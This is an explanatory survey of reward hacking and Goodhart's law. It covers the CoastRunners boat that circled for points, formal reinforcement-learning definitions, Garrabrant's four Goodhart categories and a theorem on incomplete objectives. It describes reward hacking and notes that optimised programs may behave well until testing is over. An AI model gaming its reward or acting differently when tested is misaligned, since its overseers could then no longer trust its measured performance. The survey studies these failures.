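# Formal definitions of reward hacking and the four Goodhart categories

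## Proxies, Goodhart's law and the basic terms of reinforcement learning

Reward hacking is a failure of AI systems that learn by trial and error. Designers give such a system a score that captures only part of what they want, and the system finds a way to raise the score that serves them badly. Researchers collected examples for years before anyone defined the failure mathematically. In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorted such failures into four kinds (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) in a post on an internet forum. From 2020 onwards, papers at the large machine learning conferences began to state exactly what goes wrong and when. It is not obvious how much of Garrabrant's informal classification carried over into the formal definitions, and comparing the two requires some vocabulary.

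### The boat and its two rewards

In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who described the case in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

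The *true reward* is the quantity the designers want to increase, here something like finishing the race fast. The *proxy reward* is the imperfect stand-in that training increases, here the points. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which grew out of the forum post, calls these the goal and the metric.

Nobody at OpenAI wrote the true reward down as a formula. Applying the formal definitions of reward hacking requires the modelling assumption that each situation in the race has a definite true value. Retellings of the case also tend to state the result a little more strongly than OpenAI did. DeepMind (2020), for instance, wrote that the reward for hitting targets "changed the optimal policy" to going in circles. OpenAI reported that circling scored higher than completing the course in the normal way. This is enough to show the problem, but it doesn't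 show that circling was optimal, because another strategy may have scored even higher.

### Two wordings of Goodhart's law

The usual name for trouble with proxies is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and adopted targets for the money supply as a more manageable step on the way. Each country naturally picked the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 would have explained some of that. What struck Goodhart, in a first-person account that a central-banking blog put online, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), was that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the very measures that the banks had chosen. (Luck might account for part of this, since the measure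 with the steadiest record probably owes some of its record to chance. Luck alone would not push it to the bottom of the list.)

Goodhart wrote in *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" as soon as "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, with no deeper theory behind it.

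The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper about the auditing of British universities. Strathern was building on an essay by Keith Hoskin on accountability, and had examination results in mind.

Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities, money and income, that economists had estimated from past data. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the relationship may be genuine but depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, so changing those institutions can undo it. Strathern's sentence, by contrast, mentions only the measure, and alludes to what it was supposed to measure only through the word "good". Her version also drops the hedge "tend to" and is easier to apply in other fields.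 *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks, arguing that a test score stops tracking ability once developers tune their systems to the test.

Neither sentence implies that the thing people want gets worse, since a relationship can collapse while the goal merely stops improving. Manheim and Garrabrant stay close to the 1975 wording, defining a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. They also remark that writers have applied the law so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, quote both wordings and then draw a stronger prediction from them, that optimising the proxy will at first raise the true objective and past some point lower it. This is a claim about the true reward itself, and it needs an argument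 that neither wording contains.

Goodhart later helped to express the 1975 version mathematically. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a statistician who fits a prediction rule to data that nobody has manipulated and then publishes it, so that the next group of people can alter their data, at a cost, to get a better prediction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule adds 2 points for each unit of some characteristic, and faking *a* units costs a person 2*a*². Faking gains the person 2*a* points, so the best amount to fake is half a unit. Everyone's prediction rises by 1 point, but nobody's real outcome changes. With quadratic costs like these, the inflation grows with the square of the rule's coefficient, so people fake most the characteristics with the largest coefficients. A statistician who knows the costs can correct for this by subtracting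 1 point from every prediction, so the collapse is avoidable in this model, at least when someone foresees it.

The people in that model respond to the rule because they want something from it. In the boat race, a search for a high score was enough to break the link between points and racing, even with no such people involved. Describing that search requires the terms of reinforcement learning.

### States, actions, policies and return

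Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. Its standard model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build one from six ingredients, as do Karwowski and colleagues:

- a set of states the agent can be in
- a set of actions it can take
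- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for each state and action
- a probability distribution over starting states
- a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state
- a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there.

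The boat race can be simplified to an MDP with two states, Track and Lagoon, and two actions, stay and move. Staying on the Track represents racing, and staying in the Lagoon represents circling. Moving takes the boat to the other state. The boat starts on the Track, and γ is 1/2. The true reward is 1 for staying on the Track and 0 otherwise. The proxy reward is 1 for staying on the Track, 3 for staying in the Lagoon and 0 for moving. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

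Both reward functions apply to the same environment, so the papers often start from an MDP without reward, in which everything except the reward function is fixed, and then examine what happens under different reward functions.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in the same state, so with two states and two actions there are four deterministic policies. A *stochastic* policy chooses randomly in at least one state. For example, the boat might stay or move with equal probability when it is on the Track.

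Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward that arrives *t* steps after the start is multiplied by γ^*t*, so with γ at 1/2 the first reward counts in full, the next for a half, and the one after for a quarter. The *return* of a single run is the sum of its discounted rewards, and the *expected return* of a policy, written J(π), is the average return over all the runs the policy might produce. A boat that stays on the Track forever has a return of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 in both true and proxy reward. A boat that heads straight for the Lagoon and stays there earns no proxy reward on the first step and 3 on each step after that, so its proxy return is 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 3, while its true return is 0. No policy has a proxy return above 3, so a boat that maximises points abandons the race.

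### The occupancy measure and why return is linear

Adding up rewards step by step hides something useful. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γ^*t* × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step *t*)

Skalse and colleagues call the same quantity "visit counts". Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 for the boat, rather than to 1 as probabilities would.

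| Policy | Track, stay | Track, move | Lagoon, stay | Lagoon, move | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: always stay on the Track | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Circle: move to the Lagoon, then stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shuttle: move at every step | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin: toss a coin on the Track, stay once in the Lagoon | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 8/3 |

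Under the coin policy, the chance that the boat is still on the Track halves at every step, and so does the discount, so the discounted visits to the Track total 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. The coin splits these evenly between staying and moving, 2/3 each. The remaining 2/3 goes to staying in the Lagoon.

To get the returns in the last two columns, multiply each occupancy by the reward for that state and action, and add. For the coin policy the proxy return is 1 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 8/3. This works in every MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1. The expected reward at step *t* is the sum, over all states and actions, of the probability of that state and action at step *t* times R(s, a). Expected return adds these up over all steps with weights γ^*t*. Since R(s, a) is the same at every step, one can collect all the terms that belong to one state and action, and what multiplies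 R(s, a) is then exactly η(s, a):

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × η(s, a), summing over all states and actions

Expected return is therefore *linear* in the occupancy measure, so if one occupancy measure is a weighted average of two others, its return is the same weighted average of their returns. For example, the coin policy's row is one third of the racing row plus two thirds of the circling row, so its proxy return is one third of 2 plus two thirds of 3, or 8/3.

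Return is not linear in the probabilities of the actions, which is easy to get wrong. The coin gives staying and moving equal chances, yet the result does not lie halfway between racing and circling. To land halfway, with occupancies of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the boat has to stay on the Track with probability 2/3. One reads that off by dividing the occupancy of an action by the total for its state: 1 divided by 1 + 1/2. (Karwowski and colleagues print this formula with an extra factor of 1 − γ. It looks like a slip, since the probabilities would then add up to 1 − γ.)

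Karwowski and colleagues also describe the set of all possible occupancy measures as a polytope, a flat-sided solid with the deterministic policies at its corners. For the boat it is a triangle with corners at racing, circling and shuttling. The fourth deterministic policy stays on the Track and would leave the Lagoon, but it never enters the Lagoon, so its occupancies match those of racing. Every stochastic policy lies somewhere in the triangle. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at one or more corners, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

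A reward function amounts to a direction to climb across this shape. The true and proxy rewards are two such directions, and the danger of a proxy depends on how they differ and on where the climb starts and stops. Skalse and colleagues call linearity a key insight behind their results, and Karwowski and colleagues say that many of theirs rely on it.

### How the writings appeared, and what one can owe another

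The texts were checked to very different degrees. Garrabrant's forum post was not refereed, but it was criticized publicly afterwards. In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, for example, a reader objected among other things that the adversarial category seemed too broad to be very useful. In March 2018, Garrabrant announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) that David Manheim had helped write the post up as a paper. The paper went on arXiv, a public repository whose moderators check a manuscript's subject and basic form but do not referee its argument. Authors can post revised versions there, and Manheim and Garrabrant had reached a fourth by February 2019.

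Conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR send each paper to several expert reviewers and reject most submissions. This is a stricter test, though reviewers work quickly and may not check every proof in an appendix. Peer-reviewed work on reward hacking is also fairly new. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues knew of only one earlier peer-reviewed study that focused specifically on it, a paper by Pan and colleagues from the same year.

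A paper can cite an earlier one, borrow its words, or use its distinctions, and can do any of these without the others, so "influence" is too loose a word for how such texts are related. Karwowski and colleagues, for example, cite Goodhart for the 1975 sentence but quote Strathern's sentence right beside it without crediting anyone.

A paper uses a distinction, rather than just mentioning it, when its own definitions or theorems treat the two sides differently, so that erasing the distinction would change a result. Manheim and Garrabrant use the four kinds in this sense, since they give them separate models and divide several of them further. A later paper might make the same distinction independently, which would show agreement rather than influence. A text search will find citations and borrowed phrases, but one has to read a paper's definitions to find out whether it uses the distinction.

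## The four Goodhart categories

Garrabrant's forum post starts with two quantities. One is the goal, V. The other is a proxy, U, which has so far tended to be high when V is high and which somebody now optimises. The summary that MIRI published runs through all four categories with a single example, in which the goal is skill at basketball and the proxy is height. (The forum's words are wider than "true reward" and "proxy reward", since nobody would call a person's height a reward.)

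Manheim and Garrabrant add an actor, the regulator, who does not know enough to act on the goal G directly. The regulator instead chooses a threshold c and permits only states of the world in which a metric M is at least c.

### Regressional: selecting the noise too

Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Garrabrant models the proxy U as V + X, where V is the goal and X is noise. When U is large, V is probably large, but X probably is too, so V will tend to fall short of U. Height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

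If V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then for a case with a proxy value U of 4, the best estimate of each is 2, because they have the same distribution. In general, the expected goal is U multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance, which is one half here. About one case in 430 has a proxy value of 4 or more. Selecting the same fraction of cases by the goal itself would put the threshold at 2.83.

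This is disappointing but not harmful, because a proxy value of 6 predicts a goal of 3, which is still better than 2. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a later forum post, describes such a proxy as inefficient but not doomed, but then calls this account "a little too rosy". One reason for doubt is that the result depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose the noise is nearly always 0 but equals 10 once in a thousand cases. A proxy value of 5 then almost certainly reflects a goal of 5, since the alternative is a goal of −5 combined with a rare error. A proxy value of 10 almost certainly reflects a goal of about 0, because an error of 10 is far more common than a goal of 10. Past some point, a higher proxy value therefore predicts a lower goal value, even though the noise is independent of the goal.

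*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) proposes handling regressional Goodhart by replacing the raw score with a Bayesian estimate of the goal value, which accounts for noise. If the goal value and the noise are independent and both standard normal, a candidate with a score of 4 has an estimated goal value of 2. Using the estimate doesn't change which candidate is chosen in this case, but the chosen candidate no longer turns out worse than expected on average. In other cases the choice changes too. In the paper's example, the goal value has variance 1 and the noise is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A candidate with a score of −7 is then a better choice than one with a score of 12, because their goal values are almost certainly 3 and 2 respectively. But Bayesian estimates are often too hard to compute, and they are trustworthy only if the assumptions behind them include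 something close to the truth.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects and say it is unavoidable when the metric is inexact. In the standard normal case, if their regulator sets the threshold at 4, the permitted states average 4.4 on the metric and 2.2 on the goal.

### Extremal: leaving the range where the proxy worked

The worlds where a proxy takes an extreme value may be very different from the ordinary worlds where people saw it track the goal. Extreme worlds are rare, so the goal can be low in all of them without much effect on the overall correlation. For example, height is a proxy for basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", owed his height to a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.

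Garrabrant's mathematical example uses two correlated normal variables, U and V, and excludes every point outside a ball around the centre. The ball represents a limit on what is possible that doesn't depend on the correlation. Someone samples many points and keeps the one with the largest U. The table uses invented values, with a standard deviation of 1 for both variables, a correlation of 0.8 and a ball of radius 5.

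| Proxy value | Expected goal without the boundary | Expected goal with the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 |

The point with the largest possible proxy value is at the edge of the ball, where U is 5 and V has to be 0. With enough sampling, the boundary determines which point is selected, and the correlation no longer matters. But the best of a thousand points will usually have a proxy value a little above 3, where the boundary makes almost no difference. Finding one above 4.5 takes on the order of a hundred million points. Demski and Garrabrant consider the extremal kind especially scary because weak optimisation may give no sign that anything is wrong.

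Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways that extremal Goodhart can occur. In *model insufficiency*, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the metric is a simplification that fits only the observed range. Their formula combines the goal's value at an observed state with its slope there, which can be read as a straight-line approximation. Suppose the goal is s − s²/10 for some quantity s, and all the observations have s close to 0. The metric M = s then looks accurate, since at s = 1 the metric is 1 and the goal is 0.9. But a regulator who requires a metric of at least 10 will permit only states in which the goal is zero or negative.

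In a *change of regime*, the relationship between the metric and the goal changes beyond some point, so even a perfect fit to the observed range would not help there. In their model, the goal G equals M + x while the metric M is at most a, and M + y above that. They mention wind speed, which relates to height differently below and above the top of the atmospheric boundary layer. If x and y are constants and y is smaller, G drops once, at a, and then keeps rising with M. So the model shows a relationship changing, but it doesn't show that raising the metric further always makes things worse.

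The boat race fits the extremal category fairly well, since points and progress presumably rose together in ordinary play but not in the lagoon.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest optimising less hard, by a method called quantilization. It starts with a distribution of actions for which the proxy's average error is known to be at most c, then picks at random from the top fraction f of those actions, as ranked by the proxy. In the worst case all the error is concentrated in that fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With an average error of 0.02, the expected overestimate could be as high as 0.2 when choosing from the top tenth of actions, and 2 when choosing from the top hundredth. They admit it's unclear where a trusted distribution would come from, and that whoever sets f can keep improving the apparent results until the method suddenly fails.

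### Causal: changing the proxy by hand

A proxy can be correlated with a goal without causing it, either because the goal causes the proxy or because something else causes both. Raising the proxy directly then leaves the goal unchanged. In Garrabrant's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that tall people tend to be good at basketball and starts practising. Height is the goal and basketball skill is the proxy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

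Garrabrant's post also contains a test for this category, which is to sample worlds without changing the proxy and keep those in which it is already high. If the problem disappears, it was causal. In the standard normal example, finding a proxy value of 4 predicts a goal of 2, because part of the 4 probably came from the goal. If somebody sets the proxy to 4 instead, the predicted goal is 0, the same as for anyone picked at random. The shortfall from 4 to 2 is regressional, and no choice of method removes it. The further loss, from 2 to 0, comes from the intervention.

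Manheim and Garrabrant draw three diagrams, which differ in where the regulator intervenes:

- **Shared cause.** Something causes both the metric and the goal, and the regulator sets that. A teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which raises their scores on two different tests.
- **Intermediary.** The goal affects the metric through a third variable, and the regulator sets that variable. For instance, learning leads pupils to finish their homework, which raises their grades, and a teacher hands out the answers.
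- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator sets the metric itself. A teacher changes the grades.

The shared-cause case shows that a Goodhart effect, as they define it, need not be harmful. Let the metric and the goal each equal a common cause plus independent noise, with the cause and both noise terms standard normal, so that the metric and goal have a correlation of one half. A regulator who fixes the common cause at 3 raises the average of both from 0 to 3. The correlation falls to zero, since only the noise terms still vary, but the goal has improved. The regulator can no longer use the metric to improve the goal further.

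Their definition also differs from the forum post's. Garrabrant's original wording suggests that someone mistakes a correlation for a cause, but the later paper says the causal kind requires no misunderstanding. People who build windmills where a wind-speed model predicts strong wind may have a good model, but enough windmills will slow the wind. A regulator who has the causal diagram wrong but only *selects* on it will get regressional or extremal effects, not causal ones. The paper is inconsistent about this, since it later attributes causal effects to mistaken understanding or "simple lack of foresight". In the same year, Manheim (2018) wrote in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that the causal kind is always a mistake of understanding. The two papers can perhaps be reconciled if failing to foresee the effect of one's own windmills counts as a mistake.

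Garrabrant's remedy is to infer the causal structure statistically and check that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on it. Manheim disputes that this is feasible, arguing that even randomised trials cannot establish the structure well unless they test every combination of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. Manheim also argues that caution about side effects would not help much, because a planner predicts them with the same faulty causal model. Manheim's example is a campaign against birds that eat crops, by people who overlook that the birds also eat insects. When a commenter asked in what sense finding causes is computationally hard, Manheim cited a paper and disclaimed expertise in computational complexity, so the objection is better supported by the practical examples than by the theory.

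### Adversarial: someone else aims at the proxy

The fourth category requires a second agent whose goal, W, competes with V for common resources. If this agent knows that somebody is optimising U as a proxy for V, it has a reason to make large values of U coincide with large values of W. For example, aspiring professional players might lie about their height.

Under this model, secrecy may be a partial defence, since an agent that does not know the proxy cannot aim at it. Demski and Garrabrant offer no general remedy, but they explain that the category matters even to someone with no obvious enemies, because a search through a large enough space of possible programs is bound to find some that pursue adversarial strategies. These programs have a reason to behave well until testing is over.

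Manheim and Garrabrant divide the category according to whether the regulator offers incentives. Without incentives they speak of *adversarial misalignment*: the agent acts first, knowing how the regulator will later select. One form of this, which they call Campbell's law, has its own model:

M_R = G_R + X, and M_A = G_A · X

The subscripts stand for the regulator and the agent. The agent chooses its metric M_A after seeing the regulator's, and pushes the world towards states where M_A is high. A product is high when both factors are large and positive, or when both are large and negative, so at this stage high values of M_A are no guide to the agent's goal. The regulator then selects for high M_R. This throws out nearly all the states in which X is negative, and what remains are states where X and G_A are both high. The regulator has finished the agent's work without knowing it. (Manheim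 and Garrabrant allow X any mean, but the agent's metric and goal are uncorrelated at the start only if the mean is zero.)

*Cobra effects* are failures that arise when the regulator gives the agent an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The regulator's payment adds its metric, M_R, to the agent's existing goals. In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had not considered, such as breeding snakes. In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent only selects harder, which makes a regressional or extremal problem worse.

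A reader commenting on the paper's forum announcement, *new paper expanding on the goodhart taxonomy*, asked for a concrete example of a non-causal cobra effect. Recruiters whose bonus depends on the test scores of the people they hire could probably provide one. If they coach applicants, that is a normal cobra effect. In the non-causal version, they search a much larger pool for high scorers. This changes nobody's score, but the scores of the people they hire will overstate ability by more than before.

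The same reader described a grant-maker who wants practical applications and funds proposals that promise them, while researchers write about applications but keep doing theory. The reader thought this was misalignment, but it could equally be called a cobra effect, since a grant is also an incentive. The paper's definitions are not enough to determine which it is.

### What each category requires

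The four categories can be ordered by what each requires. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so they can occur when someone picks from a list without changing anything. Causal effects also need an intervention, and adversarial effects need another agent. For example, a manager who chooses among existing job applicants by height can encounter regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects become possible when the manager starts giving applicants platform shoes to make them taller, and adversarial effects become possible when applicants learn that the manager is measuring height.

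Demski and Garrabrant order the categories differently, by how much optimisation it usually takes for each to appear. Their rough order is regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. Causal comes before extremal because carrying an umbrella to bring rain fails on the first attempt, whereas the ball in Garrabrant's example does no damage until the search is very thorough. They conclude that solving the early kinds is no evidence of having solved the later ones.

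The adversarial category differs from the other three because it is defined by who breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal, rather than by how it breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant write that other agents produce Goodhart effects by any of the earlier routes. For example, an applicant who lies about height is manipulating the metric, just as the regulator does in the third causal diagram.

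### The original laws and the forum's objections

Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that "the categories proposed do not match what was originally discussed". They say this is because nobody had formally laid out Goodhart's law or related laws. The closest related law, by the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more it will attract corruption and distort the process it is meant to monitor. This matches one part of the adversarial category but does not involve noise or the edge of a ball.

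The forum reader who found the adversarial category too broad had two further objections. One was that the regressional kind is not what Goodhart meant. If taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, then height remains as good a measure after selection as before, and its relationship to skill has not collapsed. The reader suggested either dropping the category or reserving Goodhart's name for losses beyond what an imperfect proxy makes inevitable.

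Whether that is right depends on the statistic used. In the standard normal case, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 over all states. It is only about 0.27 among the states that a regulator with a threshold of 4 permits, because these states vary little in the proxy but still vary a lot in the noise. This drop fits the taxonomy paper's definition, the collapse of a statistical relationship. But the rule for predicting the goal, half the proxy value, is exactly as accurate above the threshold as below it. The reader had noticed the drop in correlation and doubted that it was what Garrabrant had in mind. On the whole, the objection seems sound, at least for well-behaved noise, because a central bank in 1975 would have had no reason to complain about a forecasting rule that kept working this well.

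The other objection was that Garrabrant defines most of the categories statistically but the adversarial one in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the four do not overlap or that they cover everything. The reader later more or less accepted this as the best anyone could do. Overlap does cause trouble in practice. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a failed attempt to place power in one of the categories. When people agree more with someone powerful, this looks adversarial if they are flattering that person on purpose, and regressional if nobody intends anything.

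Manheim had conceded much of the point about breadth before replying. In September 2018, in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim called the paper's adversarial part incomplete and too focused on an agent facing a regulator, and proposed five kinds of failure to replace it. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, develops the five:

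- *Accidental steering*: several agents together push a system past a point that none of them would have reached alone, as when fleets in different regions each take a modest catch and the fish population collapses.
- *Coordination failure*: agents with compatible goals waste resources competing, as when scientists spend their time on grant applications.
- *Adversarial optimisation*: an opponent exploits the gaps in a victim's model, as when a chess program steers for the openings its opponent plays worst.
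- *Input spoofing and filtering*: an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence, for example with fake reviews.
- *Goal co-option*: an opponent gets into the system the victim runs on and changes its reward function, its data or its output.

The first two can happen without hostility, so "adversarial" was a misleading as well as a broad name for failures among several agents. The paper lists four single-agent failures: regressional, the two extremal kinds, and causal.

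Manheim replied directly to the reader in December 2019, mostly with a reading list. Manheim mainly argued that every failure among several agents is fundamentally a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This deals with the mixture of definitions fairly well, because the statistical categories then describe the mechanism and the agents are a cause of it. Manheim addressed whether the regressional kind belongs under Goodhart's law only by pointing to further writing on how it differs from the extremal kind.

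In a later proposal, *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, Mateusz sets out ideas credited to a colleague named Justin. The proposal tries to remove the mixture altogether by treating every Goodhart problem as a mistake about a causal diagram. The mistake may be about which variables affect which (structure), the form of a dependence (function), or the distribution of the random parts (randomness). Causal Goodhart is then an error of structure, extremal Goodhart is an error of function, and adversarial Goodhart is just a case in which the world has changed between learning and acting. On this account, the windmill builders did have a faulty model, because a complete diagram would have included the effect of windmills on wind.

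The regressional category fits less easily. Mateusz assigns it to cases where an intervention affects the measurement directly as well as through the goal. That describes a coach who has players stand on tiptoe, but not a scout who drafts the tallest people available and is disappointed without having changed anyone's height.

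## The cost of an incomplete objective

Garrabrant's categories describe how a proxy can fail, but they don't specify conditions under which it must. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a NeurIPS 2020 paper, gives such conditions for a common kind of imperfect proxy, one that leaves out some of what people care about. The paper cites the taxonomy in passing, but its model comes from economics.

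### Contracts with gaps

In economics, a *principal* is someone who gets another person, the *agent*, to act for them. Ideally, they would have a complete contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are never complete, because nobody can foresee every circumstance and courts cannot verify some of the ones people do foresee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, so misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible input-output pair.

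Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room but doesn't mention a vase that later turns up in her way. She will still walk around it, because she expects that breaking it would cost her money, hurt her reputation, or make her feel bad. Law and custom make up for what the contract omits. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes has no such help and will knock the vase over. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model what happens when an objective omits something that matters and nothing makes up for the omission.

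### Attributes, a resource limit and floors

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, called *attributes*, each measuring something the human values. The true reward, called true utility U in the model, rises with every attribute. The human can include only J < L of the attributes in the proxy, and the proxy utility rises with each of those.

A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0. C rises with every attribute, so once C(s) reaches 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value, b.

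An AI agent, which the paper calls a robot, then moves the world smoothly through feasible states, and the proxy utility eventually approaches its highest feasible value. The human knows nothing else about the route. Utility depends directly on the state of the world, so the setup has no policies or discounted rewards.

By Theorem 1, if the state converges to a final point, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. This would increase proxy utility, so the state could not have been final.

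The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already observed informally that a system optimising a function of only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. A forum post, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, objects that this isn't obviously true if the system only has to bring its variables to plausible values. The model excludes such cases by assuming that more of any attribute mentioned in the objective is always better.

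Theorem 1 doesn't show that the human loses anything, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. The final state may even be the best one available.

### A recommender system in numbers

The paper's example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and space on the page are limited, so the example caps the sum of the squared attributes at 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers leave them out of the proxy.

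The paper describes a starting point with high diversity and well-being but gives no coordinates. Suppose the starting point is (1, 1, 7, 7) and the robot raises the two mentioned attributes together by lowering the other two.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
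| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well for most of the optimisation, and even at a proxy utility of 12 the human is much better off than at the start. The last step has by far the worst trade-off, since true utility falls by almost 1.9 while proxy utility rises by about 0.14. As in the extremal category, the problem does not appear under light optimisation.

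A proxy built on any other pair of attributes would also lead to a true utility of 14.1. Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. From (0, 0, 10, 0), where true utility is 10, fully optimising the proxy would be an improvement.

### When every incomplete proxy is costly

To state the general result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell fix some level of true utility, u. They call optimisation *u-costly* if two things hold for every route the robot might take:

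- If proxy utility keeps coming back arbitrarily close to its highest feasible value, then lim inf U ≤ u. Roughly, true utility keeps returning to u or lower.
- If proxy utility converges to that value, then lim U ≤ u, so true utility ends up at u or lower for good.

(If proxy utility has no highest value, it has to grow without limit instead.)

By Theorem 2, a condition on the world and the human's preferences is equivalent to a bad outcome. The condition is that, for every u, the set of feasible states with true utility at least u is *compact*. The bad outcome is that, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute the proxy omits, optimisation is u-costly once the floor under that attribute is low enough.

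A compact set is closed and bounded. The set here is already closed because U and C are continuous, so the condition only adds that it must be bounded. This means that if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.

The condition fails if, for example, true utility is the sum of two attributes and that sum can be at most 10. A robot that has to raise the first attribute can take from the second forever, one unit for one unit, while true utility stays at 10. When the condition fails, Theorem 2 guarantees only that *some* incomplete proxy avoids the bad outcome, and others may still be ruinous.

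The paper uses the *sensitivity* of an attribute to explain why trades eventually go bad. Sensitivity is ∂U/∂s divided by ∂C/∂s, or the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. In the recommender example this is 1/(2s). At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and engagement but only 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources to the first two raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 1/10, and each further trade in the same direction lowers utility.

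An attribute's sensitivity can fall because each extra unit is worth less (falling marginal utility) or because each extra unit uses up more resources (rising opportunity cost). In the recommender example, it falls only because of rising opportunity cost. Three conditions together guarantee compactness (Proposition 1): U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount, and each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows.

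The recommender example produces smaller losses than the theorem allows. A number's square grows as it moves away from zero in either direction, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, and the robot stops at zero however low the floor is. To get the larger losses, suppose each unit that an attribute falls below zero adds one unit to the 100 available. With floors of −50 on diversity and well-being, revenue and engagement can reach 10 each, for a proxy utility of 20 and a true utility of −80. With floors of −150, true utility falls to about −272.

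So the loss is "arbitrary" only in the sense that, for any level of utility, some floors are low enough to let utility fall that far. Once the floors are fixed, the loss is limited. The paper's introduction states that the principal ends up arbitrarily worse off from any starting state, but it omits this limit.

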